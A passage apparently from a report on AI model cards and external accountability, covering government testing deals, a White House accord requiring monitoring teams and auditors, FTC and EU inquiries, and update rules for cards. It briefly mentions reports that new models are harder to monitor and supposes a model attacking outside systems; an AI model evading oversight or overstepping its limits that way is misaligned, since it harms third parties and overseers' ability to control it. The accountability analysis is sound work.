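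Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May for the US government to test their models. But the White House doesn't plan to publish its framework for vetting models before release, as Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports. Readers of a card that mentions this vetting therefore won't know what the government tested or what would have counted as failing. The developer should at least state which version it submitted, how long the government had access to it, and whether the developer changed anything as a result.

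### The White House accord

The newest outside check comes from the accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of oversight. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them, and a board committee receives everyone's reports.

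The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have now accepted.

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
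| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist, and each company will write its own standards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the five commitments involves publishing their findings. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works as designed without checking whether any score in the system card is right.

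The accord is also voluntary. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarises its terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. 11 out of 16 companies said nothing about their earlier security promises, which is a reason not to assume that signing will lead to action that outsiders can see.

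An auditor who can read training logs could still answer questions that no outsider can, such as whether graders saw the model's reasoning. Anthropic's repeated mistakes on that point show why a second reviewer would help. For the first audits to be useful to the public, each company should name its auditor and publish a full attestation, because a statement like "An independent auditor has reviewed our safety controls" would confirm only that the company had hired someone.

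### What the Federal Trade Commission can establish

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, can demand documents that a company would not publish. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for material on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

The FTC usually looks for unfair or deceptive conduct, so it can compare what a company told customers with what its staff wrote to each other. Suppose a company writes in a model card that its model "passed all safety tests", but an internal report lists three failures. An investigator with both documents could see the contradiction at once, while an outside evaluator could not discover it by testing the product.

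The FTC is much less suited to judging science. A developer that runs a weak test and describes it accurately hasn't deceived anyone, even if its conclusion is wrong. Investigations can also take years, and the documents the agency subpoenas usually stay confidential unless it brings a case. In the meantime, customers choosing a model learn only that the agency is investigating.

The European Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk, its November questions cover the number of safety incidents, how the companies changed their risk assessments afterwards, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Officials could compare the answers with the companies' published cards, which would check the cards' accuracy better than rereading them would.

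### When to update a description

A description that was accurate at launch can later become false. EU rules partly address this by requiring a developer that keeps training a model on new data to update its public data summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Companies that signed the EU Code of Practice normally have to update the confidential Model Report on their most capable models at least every six months, and earlier if their reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. California requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified model.

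Six months is too long for many changes that affect users. Within a single week, for example, Opus 5.5 began answering many more of the biology prompts it should answer. A developer should add a dated entry whenever it does one of the following:

- changes the weights, including through a small round of fine-tuning
- tightens or loosens a safeguard enough to change a published result
- corrects a score, or finds that it tested the wrong version
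- discovers a training error that affects a published claim
- learns of an incident that contradicts a conclusion in the card

The last case needs the most care, because correcting a number is easier than admitting that a judgement was wrong. If a card concluded that a model was unlikely to attack outside systems and the model then attacked one, the developer should reconsider that conclusion even if every test score in the card is still correct.

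Old versions should stay online, since people may have made decisions based on them. A good entry gives the old statement, the new one, the cause and any effect on the conclusions. For an invented model, it might read:

> 4 March 2027: We corrected the score on the laboratory troubleshooting test from 58% to 66%. The grading program had marked some correct answers as wrong. The new score is above 60%, the level at which we said we would test further. We have started those tests and will publish the results by 15 April. The model remains available with its biology filters on.
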